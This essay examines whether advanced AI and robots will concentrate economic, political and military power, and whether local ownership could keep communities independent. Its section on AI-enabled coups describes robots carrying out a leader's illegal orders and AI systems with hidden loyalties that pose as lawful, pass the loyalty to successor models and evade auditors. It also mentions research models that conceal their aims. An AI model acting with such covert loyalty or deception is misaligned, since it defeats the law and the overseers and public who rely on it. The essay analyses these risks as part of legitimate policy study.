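# Concentration of power through advanced AI and robotics, and whether decentralised systems could prevent marginalisation

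## Who controls AI and robots, and what it means to be marginalised

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work people would otherwise do, and robots let it do physical work too. Relatively few companies control the most capable AI systems. Some researchers fear that whoever controls those systems and enough robots could eventually run an economy, a government and an army with little help from other people, who would then lose the influence they have today. Others expect the same technology to become cheap enough for towns, cooperatives and small countries to provide for themselves and stay independent.

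By the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems write software, solve research-level mathematics problems and finish computer tasks that take a skilled person hours, but people still have to check the results. Robots are far less advanced. They are good at repetitive work in factories and warehouses but much less dependable at varied physical work in kitchens, fields or repair shops.

### Poor, dependent, or without a say

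*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a 2026 post by Stead and Hobbs for the newsletter Governing Transformative AI, draws on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Power concentration, then, means that a small group gains lasting control over economic, political or military decisions that others can no longer check. Size alone is not enough, because an enormous company can still answer to courts, tax authorities, competitors and its own staff.

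When power becomes concentrated, other people are marginalised, meaning that they lose any effective say over the decisions that govern their lives, even if they remain materially well off. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which elections continue but AI companies supply most of the government's revenue, so politicians mostly cater to the companies. People can still vote in that future, but their votes have very little effect.

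Marginalisation is distinct from poverty and dependence, and people can suffer any one of them without the others. A poor farming district in a working democracy lacks money but can help to vote out a government. A city that buys all its gas from abroad is dependent because its suppliers could cut it off, yet it may be rich and govern itself well. The subjects of a generous autocrat may live comfortably with no say in how they are governed. Hadshar allows that AI automation might produce so much wealth that politically powerless people live better than today's very rich, provided that those in power choose to allow it. Such comfort would be insecure, because those in power could later choose otherwise.

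The distinction matters because a remedy for one condition can leave the others untouched. A guaranteed income relieves poverty but leaves its recipients dependent on whoever pays it. A village that owns a robot becomes less dependent, but does not gain more say in national government. Dependence gives the supplier power over those it supplies, and that power is dangerous when no law restrains its use, when no other supplier exists and when the supplier needs nothing in return.

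Community autonomy is a community's ability to meet its basic needs and make its own rules without a stronger actor's permission. A community can have one of these abilities without the other. For example, an off-grid village may feed itself on land that a ministry can reassign by decree, while a city-state may write its own laws but import nearly all its food.

### When concentration becomes extreme

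Stead and Hobbs use the term "extreme AI-driven power concentration" only when AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire power, that actor uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A dictator who took over with tanks and a secret police wouldn't qualify, because AI didn't enable him to take power. A firm that has a monopoly on the best models but sells to everyone under effective regulation wouldn't qualify, because it hasn't disempowered the majority. A junta that governs through AI surveillance for five years and then falls wouldn't qualify either, because its rule wasn't entrenched.

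Of these conditions, AI would make the most difference to entrenchment, if Stead and Hobbs are right about how it could happen. Rulers and company heads have so far needed generals, officials and senior staff, who might refuse orders or challenge them, but loyal AI systems could take over their work. Automation could also make ordinary people's labour and military service redundant. A self-reinforcing technical lead could shut out the foreign rivals who sometimes bring a regime down. Values built into AI systems might persist after leaders die or societies change their minds. Finally, a society might come to rely on systems it can no longer replace.

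The definition suits people who study global catastrophe, but its threshold is too high for small communities, because marginalisation can start well below "extreme". An island state or a mining region could lose every effective say over its affairs and still fall outside the definition because most of humanity had kept theirs.

Experts rated power centralisation among the most serious AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. Power centralisation scored 3.47 on a severity scale from 1 to 5, just below the three risks that tied for the top at 3.49. The experts who rated it gave it on average an 18% chance of causing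 catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and organisations add no new AI-specific measures (95% interval 12% to 25%), and 11% if they make pragmatic efforts. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The 18% includes outcomes much less severe than a permanent AI-backed regime. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of global democratic collapse, and the financial threshold is far easier to reach than the collapse of democracy. The category also combines concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, so it mixes having no say with being poor. Saeri and colleagues add that their panellists were risk specialists, who may worry more than their peers and tend to give extreme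 outcomes higher odds than proven forecasters do. The category's ranking against other AI risks is probably more informative than the percentage.

### The chain of control

AI systems depend on a chain of suppliers, and the number of firms varies greatly between stages of that chain. Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with ten equal firms has an HHI of 1,000, and a monopoly has an HHI of 10,000.

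Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. TSMC's position has since weakened a little. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung released chips from the newest, "2-nanometre" generation in early 2026, ahead of TSMC. But those were processors for laptops and phones, so they don't by themselves weaken TSMC's hold on AI chip manufacturing.

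An AI chip also needs very fast memory beside it and a specialised packaging step that joins the two. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, finds that three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply all of this memory and that TSMC does 90% of the advanced packaging, which gives packaging a market concentration index (HHI) of about 8,100. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) bought more than 90% of both the memory and the packaging in 2025.

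The finished chips go into data centres. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs attribute more than two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, which would leave almost none of that 71% for Meta and Oracle. Epoch's figure is better because it is based on a count of chips by owner, though the count is incomplete.

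Companies do not always own the AI hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both rented nearly all of it. Both developers are therefore dependent in the sense above, though they are neither poor nor without influence. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that the top laboratories were leaving much of the world's AI computing power to others, but warned that their share could grow considerably within a few years.

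No single company dominates energy supply the way Nvidia dominates AI chips. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the main constraint is a wait of roughly five years to connect a new site to the American grid. Utilities, regulators and the local authorities that grant building permits have some control here, so energy is one of the few links in the AI supply chain where a town or region already has bargaining power.

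A handful of developers use very large computing resources to train frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, the leading provider had only 19% of usage in July 2026, and the HHI was about 1,150. By these figures, the market for models is more competitive than those for memory or packaging. But OpenRouter's customers are only a fraction of all AI users, and usage figures don't show how many firms could build the next frontier model.

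Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. "Decentralised AI" can mean that many independent parties share a system's ownership, training or operation. An open-weight model is decentralised only in its operation. One company typically trains it in a data centre, and thousands of people then run it on their own machines. These users control their copies but not whether there will be a next version.

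The chain ends in robots and the software that runs them. A single market-share figure would mean little here, because "robot" covers welding arms, warehouse vehicles and humanoids, and different firms lead in each. General-purpose robots, which software can direct to do many kinds of physical work, matter most for communities. If such a robot needs a model on a distant server, or updates and spare parts from its maker, its owner depends on those suppliers and doesn't fully control it.

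*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) ranks organisations by who supplies whom. It finds chip and infrastructure firms upstream, and the United States government, its military and India among the buyers downstream. The data come from public web sources and a search that started from large model providers, so the exact ranks are not very reliable. Being a buyer also doesn't show that a government is weak, because governments can pass laws, block exports and send in the police.

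### Income and political power today

The world economy looks rather dispersed compared with that chain. Hadshar's baseline in the 80,000 Hours profile is that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1%. The figure for countries is slightly too low at market exchange rates. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output for 2026 at $126.3 trillion, and forecasts put the United States at about $32.6 trillion, just under 26%. The claim holds when output is adjusted for what money buys in each country. Statistics Times (2026), working from earlier IMF data, puts China first with 19.8% and the United States at 14.5%.

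The claim about companies holds easily, since no firm comes near 1% of the world economy. Hadshar's example is Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion came to about 0.6% of world output. Even that overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of the goods it buys to resell, while output counts only the value each producer adds. But five firms own most of the computing power that AI runs on, and how much that matters depends on how much of the economy comes to run on AI.

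By Hadshar's figures, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and a little over two billion live in electoral democracies. Over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. A large part of humanity therefore already has little formal say in national decisions. The argument about AI concerns whether these people would lose the informal influence they still have, and whether people in electoral democracies would end up in the same position.

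### What counts as a community

A community's ability to resist marginalisation depends heavily on its size. A household can own solar panels, a computer that runs a modest open-weight model and perhaps one day a robot, but it can't make laws or hold off a determined attacker. A cooperative can pool money for a workshop and pay someone to do repairs, but its rules bind only its members. Towns usually control land use and sometimes water or electricity, but a higher government can often withdraw that authority. A region of several million people may have a parliament, taxes, universities and some industry. A small state is also sovereign, with its own courts, borders and armed forces, and the standing to sign treaties.

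Even statehood doesn't help a community much in training a frontier model, and few of the communities in question could do it alone. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Estonia's economy will produce about $51 billion in the same year. Running a model that someone else has trained costs far less, so a cooperative or a town can take part. Whether a community can have its own AI therefore depends on whether it is a village or a country like Estonia, and on whether it wants to train a model or only use one.

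### Where the positions part

Some people argue that AI and robots will concentrate power by default, because their owners will no longer need other people's work, taxes and military service, and those people will lose the influence that this need gives them, known as labour leverage. Others argue that cheap general-purpose robots and locally run AI will let communities provide for themselves and stay independent. A third group wants to keep the strongest systems in few hands, under outside checks, because they consider wide access to dangerous capabilities the greater threat.

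Much of the disagreement is about facts that nobody knows yet:

- How long is the capability lag, the time between the first system to reach a given level of ability and the first open or rival system to match it?
- Can a community buy, run and repair robots without their maker's consent?
- How short could the robot doubling time become, meaning the time an automated industry needs to double its stock of robots and supporting equipment? A leader with a short enough one might gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
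- Have cheap weapons spread political power in the past, and would they do so again?
- Could a small community manage deterrence, that is, make an attack cost more than the attacker expects to gain? This depends partly on the offence-defence balance, the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of defending.

People also disagree about whether independence depends more on owning robots or on having legal protection. A town might own every robot it uses but have no legal protection against a neighbouring state, or it might rent them all under a constitution that its government obeys. People who agree on every number above can still disagree about which town is safer, so better forecasts wouldn't settle the question.

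## The case that AI and robots will concentrate power

A constitution protects people only while those who command force and money obey it. Writers who expect AI to concentrate power argue that rulers and owners have obeyed so far because they could not manage without everyone else, and that they might soon be able to.

The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers and owners get what they want through other people: soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers.
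2. Those people can refuse, so anyone who wants their cooperation has to offer something for it, such as wages, public services, legal rights or a vote.
3. AI and robots will eventually do the same work, cheaply enough that rulers and owners prefer them.
4. A refusal then costs the people in power nothing, and they can stop offering anything in return.

In the last step, people lose the leverage their labour gives them. Dean Ball (2026) made this case in September 2026 in the first post on OpenAI's AI Futures blog. He had joined OpenAI about six weeks earlier and presented the argument as his own view. He argues that holding political power has always required soldiers, police and a large bureaucracy, paid for by taxes on what people earned or produced. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, AI could do officials' work, and the state could tax data centres instead of wages. Ball concludes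 that power may then no longer require a bargain with society as a whole.

Rulers depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Conscripts can decline to fire on a crowd, officials can lose a file or talk to a journalist, workers can strike, and taxpayers can hide their income or emigrate. Their refusal constrains the ruler because replacing them all would be slow and expensive. Often the threat of refusal is enough, because a ruler who expects a mutiny doesn't give the order. Once a fleet of drones could do the conscripts' job, conscripts could no longer block an order by refusing it, and the ruler would have no mutiny to fear.

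Few people dispute the outline of the first two steps, which describe the past, though historians disagree about how much mass armies contributed to mass voting. The third step is a forecast. The fourth is the most open to dispute, because it assumes that people keep their rights only as long as somebody needs their cooperation.

### When wealth no longer needs workers

In a December 2024 essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the blogger L Rudolf L argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, will favour people who already have capital. Money today is surprisingly bad at buying talent, he argues, because a rich company can't easily tell who the best people are, and those it finds may prefer to start a rival. Once AI can replace labour, owners of capital can get results much more directly by paying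 for more computing power. Clever people without capital lose the usual ways up, such as founding a company or rising through one. He fears a society in which everyone's position depends on what they owned when AI replaced labour.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends the point to governments. (Laine is L Rudolf L, so the two works are not independent.) The title alludes to the "resource curse", the idea that a government living on oil revenue has little reason to educate its people or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to replace employees level by level, up to the managers. As wages shrink, the state would draw more of its revenue from AI companies and their owners, and would have less to gain from schools, hospitals and the goodwill of voters. The intelligence curse is powerful actors' loss of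 incentive to invest in people once their returns come from AI instead.

Oil states are an uncertain guide to the effects of AI, because resource-rich states have turned out very differently from one another. The comparison may also understate how much AI could concentrate power. An oil state can do without most of its people's taxes but still needs some people as soldiers, police and clerks, and AI could remove that need too.

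### Losing influence without anyone breaking the law

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if AI improved only in small increments and nobody set out to take power. In their view, people control institutions explicitly, through means such as voting and consumer choice, and also implicitly, because economies, states and cultures have needed human participation to work at all. This need has kept those systems roughly in line with human interests.

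Competition then gives each decision-maker a good local reason to reduce human involvement. A company that keeps expensive human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human decisions may fall behind faster neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to be replaced by those who go along.

People might notice power becoming concentrated, but the systems they would use to stop it are under the same pressure. If voters want a law to protect jobs, companies that profit from automation can spend some of the proceeds on lobbying and shaping public opinion. The law then comes out weaker, and the companies earn more. In a small town this could look quite ordinary, with no bribery and the council still meeting every month. The main employer automates, the council comes to depend on that employer's property tax, and planning decisions start to follow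 the company's wishes.

Whoever controls AI services can also gain control over rules. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) describes how, as AI spreads through health care, education and public administration, a supplier's choices about how a model is designed, what it costs and who may use it could begin to have effects that people used to expect from public decisions. The essay's example is the European Union, a leader in digital regulation that depends on outside providers for the core infrastructure it regulates.

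AI's speed adds to the risk that power will concentrate. Hadshar, who works at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that checks and balances evolved over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities. She isn't sure they would still work with advanced AI. A court that takes a year to rule on one automated decision may face thousands more before it finishes.

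*Gradual Disempowerment* bases its argument on incentives, without experimental evidence. The argument is more convincing for retailers and armies, which face rivals that can ruin them, than for family courts or parish councils, which have no such rivals and could keep their human members for as long as voters would pay for them. The pressure to replace people would therefore reach many public institutions indirectly, through budgets and national competition, and a rich country might resist it for quite a while.

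### Seizing power suddenly

Power could also be concentrated faster, and deliberately, if someone used AI to stage a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Today's systems fall well short of that in all such areas. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI developers would be best placed to use such AI for a coup, and Davidson and his co-authors think that established democracies would be vulnerable too. They describe three mechanisms.

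One risk is an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. A plotter who relies on people has to recruit officers and officials, any of whom may refuse or inform on him. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The robots are trained to follow both the law and his orders, but in the rush to deploy them, nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. When he gives an illegal order, the robots carry it out. Strikes achieve little, because AI can do the strikers' work. Even the leader's own supporters are in danger, since he can replace them as well.

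In that scenario everyone can at least see whom the robots obey. AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the law or the public while covertly advancing one person's interests. Davidson and his co-authors consider company leaders the most likely source, especially after AI has replaced the employees who might have exposed them. A chief executive could direct an obedient AI workforce to build a secretly loyal successor. If each generation of AI helps to design the next, the loyalty could pass from one generation to another until an army unknowingly buys a system that has it. One corrupted system could also be copied a very large number of times. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal their aims until they get a chance to act on them, so the idea is not pure speculation, although a laboratory demonstration is a long way from a military system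 that has passed independent tests.

The remaining mechanism is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Once AI can do AI research, the leading developer might improve its systems much faster than its rivals can. Its executives, or officials who oversee it, could then reserve the best version for themselves, citing security. They could use it to design weapons without human engineers, to hack into robots the army already owns, or to plan an ordinary power grab better than anyone has before. They wouldn't need to defeat the whole army, because past plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they kept other forces from intervening.

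Exclusive access would make the other mechanisms easier too, since a developer far ahead of its auditors could hide a loyalty in its AI that they have no means of finding. Davidson and his co-authors calculate that by 2030 a developer could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-equivalent AI. The estimate assumes that AI will by then need no more computation than a human brain does for the same work, and nobody knows whether it will. The advantage would still be large if the number were much smaller, because even a few million AI strategists working without rest would outnumber the strategists any government employs.

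The first two mechanisms work only after armies or ministries have put AI into important positions, so a government can block them when it decides what to buy and on what terms. Exclusive access doesn't require a government purchase, but it depends heavily on one developer getting far ahead, so the risk falls if several developers stay close to one another in capability.

Judges, soldiers and neighbouring states can tell what to resist in a coup because it happens on a particular date, has identifiable culprits and breaks the law. Gradual disempowerment gives them no such clear event to resist, and it can also make a coup easier. When ministries replace clerks with software to save money, and armies replace infantry with drones to save lives, they also remove the people who would have obstructed a coup. The officials who approved each change might be horrified to have helped a coup succeed.

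### Why central control may become more efficient

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, which is a reason to doubt that a small group could run one, even if everyone obeyed. A shopkeeper knows which lorry will return half empty and which customer likes peppermint ice cream, but she can't write it all down for a planner, so decisions have to stay with people who have this local knowledge. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), a chapter for a US National Bureau of Economic Research volume, argues that AI gradually reduces the advantage of leaving decisions to them.

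The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain's head office and the people who run two of its cafés. Each manager can make an effort that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. A manager who owns her café and its ovens could carry on alone after a quarrel with head office, so she gains more from the effort and puts more in. This is an argument for local ownership. The argument against it is that the cafés may be worth more when somebody coordinates them.

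Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, so that λ = 1 means coordination adds nothing. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of that uncoordinated value which she could obtain on her own. Central ownership is sure to produce more in total when

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could get a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), head office should own her café when coordination raises the value of her effort by more than 60%. If she could get nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also be better below the threshold.

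Hayek's point limits when the inequality applies. If the manager can't pass on what she knows, her café is useless to head office without her, the gains from coordinating the two cafés vanish, and she should own hers. AI removes this limit as sales data, sensors, transcripts and recordings of skilled people at work turn her knowledge into something head office can store and copy, so the inequality applies again.

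There is also the limit on how much a headquarters can take in. With N cafés, of which head office can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α = 0.2. If head office can follow only 10 of them, coordination has to multiply the value of effort about twelvefold before this condition guarantees that central ownership is better. If AI lets head office follow all 100, a gain of a little over 20% is enough. Most of the change comes from attention, which is what AI systems with large memories and fast processing supply.

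Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retailing. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. According to census studies they cite, businesses with a single shop accounted for about half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 and a third in 2007. These figures are consistent with the theory but are weak evidence for it, because the change happened long before today's AI and national chains also grew for other reasons, such as cheaper capital and better logistics.

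Decentralisation survives in their account under several conditions:

- Some knowledge resists copying. People still have the edge in dexterity, in reading faces and in rare cases for which little data exists, and some people's tastes are too odd to predict.
- Distance causes delay. A signal needs at least several minutes to reach Mars and return, so a rover has to decide for itself, and a drone in combat may have only milliseconds.
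- Laws can require it, through competition policy, limits on pooling data, or professional licences that keep a pilot or doctor in charge.
- People may simply want a human judge or therapist, even when a machine would do as well.

Distance helps a community less than it seems to. A drone that makes its own combat decisions is decentralised in the engineering sense, but a distant government may own it and set its aims, in which case the people living beneath it gain nothing from the decentralisation. The legal conditions are more useful, but they depend on who makes the law.

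AI can also spread knowledge outwards from the centre, a possibility that matters more for small communities, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give it only a short paragraph. If AI can bring a specialist hospital's expertise to a village clinic, the clinic may be able to treat patients it once had to refer elsewhere. They accept that this could make local control workable where it wasn't before, but still expect central control to prevail wherever assets depend strongly on one another. They think the exceptions will cover a shrinking share of the economy, though the decline may be uneven because local judgement is especially valuable in turbulent times.

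In this model, the parties agree to whichever ownership arrangement produces the most, so the model explains why sensible people might centralise willingly. It doesn't by itself show that they would lose political power, since a fully centralised café chain still has to follow food safety rules. They would lose it only if economic control turned into political control by one of the routes above.

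### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November 2026 post by the pseudonymous writer nonplus in Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

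Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. On the most natural reading of the post, routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. A company has to overcome its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

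The numbers combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, but of narrower questions. Breaking a large question into small ones can expose a mistake in the reasoning, but it doesn't add data. It can also make the result very sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If a route has five hurdles and the plotters have a 75% chance of clearing each one, they succeed 24% of the time. At 70% per hurdle they succeed 17% of the time, and at 80% they succeed 33% of the time. Hardly anyone can tell a 70% hurdle from an 80% one in a world that doesn't exist yet. nonplus says that the ranges are wide.

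The 23% estimate applies only if both assumptions hold. If the chance of that is 50%, this scenario contributes about 11.5% to the overall risk, plus whatever risk remains when the assumptions fail. The threshold of 25 people, like Stead and Hobbs's definition, is also too strict to capture what small communities have to fear. Rule by a party of ten thousand, or by the owners of fifty large companies, would fall in the other 77%. The probability that small communities become marginalised could therefore be much higher than this estimate.

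Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) attacks seemingly precise catastrophe estimates in general and recommends examining the pathways and assumptions behind them. Its two writers claim no special knowledge of AI but have spent years on predictions of environmental disaster. By their standard, the list of routes is the valuable part of nonplus's work. The claim that presidents are more dangerous than chief executives rests on a reason readers can check, that governments already command police and armies, and does not depend on whether the total is 10% or 40%.

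### Votes, jobs and governments

People replaced by machines would still have votes, and many would own houses, shares or pension savings. AI might even give their votes more influence. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a hopeful scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their past statements. Most voters currently lack the time and expertise to do this.

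However, better information helps only if the vote still decides something, and Ball, like Hadshar, warns that voting can continue while people lose their power. Election results take effect because officials act on them and armed forces don't overturn them, and shares have value because courts enforce shareholders' rights. If machines controlled by one person do the enforcing, that person can ignore both election results and shareholders' rights. Ownership also offers little protection to people with few assets, and broad access to AI doesn't necessarily spread the gains. Stead and Hobbs point out that a developer could make its systems widely available and still capture almost all the economic benefit.

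Even so, the pessimists' fourth step goes too far if it means that nobody keeps rights without leverage. Retired people neither work nor fight, yet democracies pay them pensions and court their votes. A pessimist can reply, correctly, that pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves. No society has yet put nearly all its adults in the pensioners' position at once, so the example doesn't settle the dispute.

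Another objection is that AI may complement human labour for a long time, making workers more productive instead of redundant. The human advantages that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list support this, as does how poorly robots perform outside factories and warehouses. Davidson and his co-authors cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1, but lower costs won't make workers redundant if robots can't do their jobs.

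This is a strong objection to any claim that leverage will vanish soon. It is a weaker reason to relax, because people can keep their wages and still lose their leverage. Cooks and electricians might earn good money for decades while automated police and weapons end their ability to resist a government. A ruler needs only enough loyal force to stay in office, which requires much less automation than running the whole economy. If a few thousand technicians remain indispensable, they could also hold a great deal of power over the ruler while everyone else has none. Marginalisation depends on which jobs are automated first, and on whether the people who keep theirs are numerous and willing to refuse on others' behalf.

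The last objection is that governments can restrain companies through courts, tax inspectors and police, and nonplus relies on this to keep the company routes down to 8%. But governments may not use these powers. In September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the accord recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

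Governments could also become too dependent on AI companies to act against them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that states will need AI to find flaws in software, detect fraud and defend against other countries' AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. A government can threaten a supplier it can replace, which is roughly the situation today because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in capability. That would change if one of them pulled far ahead and the army ran on its systems.

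A government strong enough to control every AI company is itself a danger if most of the risk comes from heads of government. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, said in a CBS interview reproduced in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He would prefer some joint oversight by several elected governments. He has an obvious interest in not handing his company to one government, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives.

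Ball accepts the whole diagnosis but rejects the most radical decentralisation as the remedy. He wants a balance in which no actor or small group of actors can dominate the rest, and he argues that a world where any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of people is also unbalanced. His employer would benefit from an outcome that preserves large AI developers. But he also says that individuals need broad access to AI and control over almost all aspects of the tools they use, and that no company or oligopoly should determine the economy. Advocates of local AI and cheap robots disagree with him about whether ordinary people and small communities could have that much control without owning the machines.

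## The case that cheap robots and locally run AI can keep communities independent

A robot that can replace a farm worker can also work for that farm worker. If machines let the powerful manage without everybody else, they might let everybody else manage without the powerful, provided that enough people own some. The argument for local ownership starts from this symmetry. In its strongest form it has five premises, each open to a different question:

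1. Communities become dependent when they can't make what they need or sell anything others want. (Would owning machines end that dependence, or do communities also need political guarantees?)
2. A general-purpose robot with a good enough local model can grow food, build, repair things and maintain an energy supply. (Will communities have capable models, and can they run and repair the robots themselves?)
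3. Mass production will make such robots as affordable as cars. (What will a useful robot cost to buy and keep working?)
4. A community that can live without outside income can refuse bad terms. (Could the leader in automated production outgrow everyone else so far that refusing no longer helps?)
5. Many such communities are hard to dominate at once. (Could a small community deter an automated military, and have cheap weapons spread political power before?)

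If all five hold, a town or small country could keep its own rules even if a few companies had much better AI. This case is about future machines, because today's robots are far from being able to run a farm.

### Refusing a bad offer

Suppose each household in a town needs $600 a month to live on. It earns $800 from the local mine and another $200 from gardens and odd jobs. If the mining company threatens to close the mine unless it gets control of the town's water, the town has to give in, because households can't live on $200. But if the town owned robots that grew food, fixed roofs and maintained solar panels, and their work was worth $500 a month to each household, the town could refuse. Each household would still lose $800 a month if the mine closed, but it would have $700 left, which is enough to live on.

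The town can stay independent and still trade for things it doesn't make. It may never need to turn down a company's offer, because a company that knows the town can manage without it has a reason to offer better terms.

But being able to refuse gives the town no influence over a company or government that wants nothing from it. One that wants the town's land may not accept a refusal. A government can also create a need for money where none existed. Colonial governments in Africa imposed hut taxes, often payable in cash, partly to push farmers who fed themselves into wage labour, so being able to live without outside income didn't keep those farmers independent.

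Robots would therefore directly help a community meet its basic needs, which is one part of autonomy. Whether they would also help it make its own rules depends on what a stronger actor can do to a community that refuses to comply.

### Who would own the robots

The labour economist Richard Freeman gives a simple argument for ownership in *Who owns the robots rules the world*, an article for the reference site IZA World of Labor. He imagines a robot that can take over your job and earn what you earn now. If you own the robot, you keep the income and gain the free time, but if somebody else owns the same robot, they collect the income and you look for new work at lower pay.

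Freeman expects people to keep finding work, because machines will be better at some tasks than at others. But he worries that the machines' owners will receive most of the gains, which he compares to feudalism. He doubts that trade unions are still strong enough to win workers a share, or that governments with tight budgets and ageing populations will redistribute enough. So he wants workers to own capital through pension funds, share purchases and, above all, employee ownership, in which staff own part of their firm.

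The article predates today's AI (its examples include online lecture videos and IBM's Watson), but its thought experiment doesn't depend on any particular machine. Its remedy, employee ownership, is more vulnerable because it reaches people through their jobs, and a company that never hires anyone has no employees to give shares to. Workers would have to build up their stakes while companies still employ people.

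Shares also protect people against different risks than robots do. A share in a robot company can keep paying after a flood ruins the local harvest, but it doesn't let the shareholder send the company's robots to mend the town's water pump. A town that owns a robot can use it to mend the pump, unless the robot was lost in the flood too.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders have both proposed that the public should own part of the large AI companies. In an interview for Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026), B Cavello, director of emerging technologies at the Aspen Institute, instead favours "public AI", meaning open-source systems that anyone can use and build on for local needs. This is partly because the companies' economic future is so uncertain. Public AI aims to spread the capability itself, so that the big companies are no longer the only suppliers.

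A town that wants its own machines also has to decide who in the town owns them, and there are precedents for sharing expensive equipment. OpenUK's *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026) compares AI computing to railways, electricity and telecommunications, which people needed to take part in economic life but could not afford to build individually. Societies responded with public utilities, cooperatives and common carriage, the duty to serve all customers on fair terms. American farmers, for instance, got electricity from the 1930s onwards largely through their own cooperatives, and a village could share a harvesting robot in much the same way. But the farmers' cooperatives borrowed from the federal government, so even this success for local ownership depended on a supportive national government.

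Lorenzo Pieri's proposal for a "Robotic Commons" relies on publicly chartered autonomous companies. A public charter can oblige a company to serve everyone in its area, which private ownership doesn't do. But the community then depends on whoever can amend the charter.

*Peaceful Anarcho-Accelerationism* (2026) presents the most radical version. It proposes a "Liberation Stack" of shared systems for energy, manufacturing, food, communication, knowledge and governance, built on existing open-source technology. Under full automation, people would ask the robotic commons for what they need, within ecological limits, and money would disappear. As evidence that shared systems can operate at scale, the paper cites Linux, Wikipedia, the Catalan community network guifi.net, Spain's Mondragon cooperatives, and Rojava, a self-governing region in Syria.

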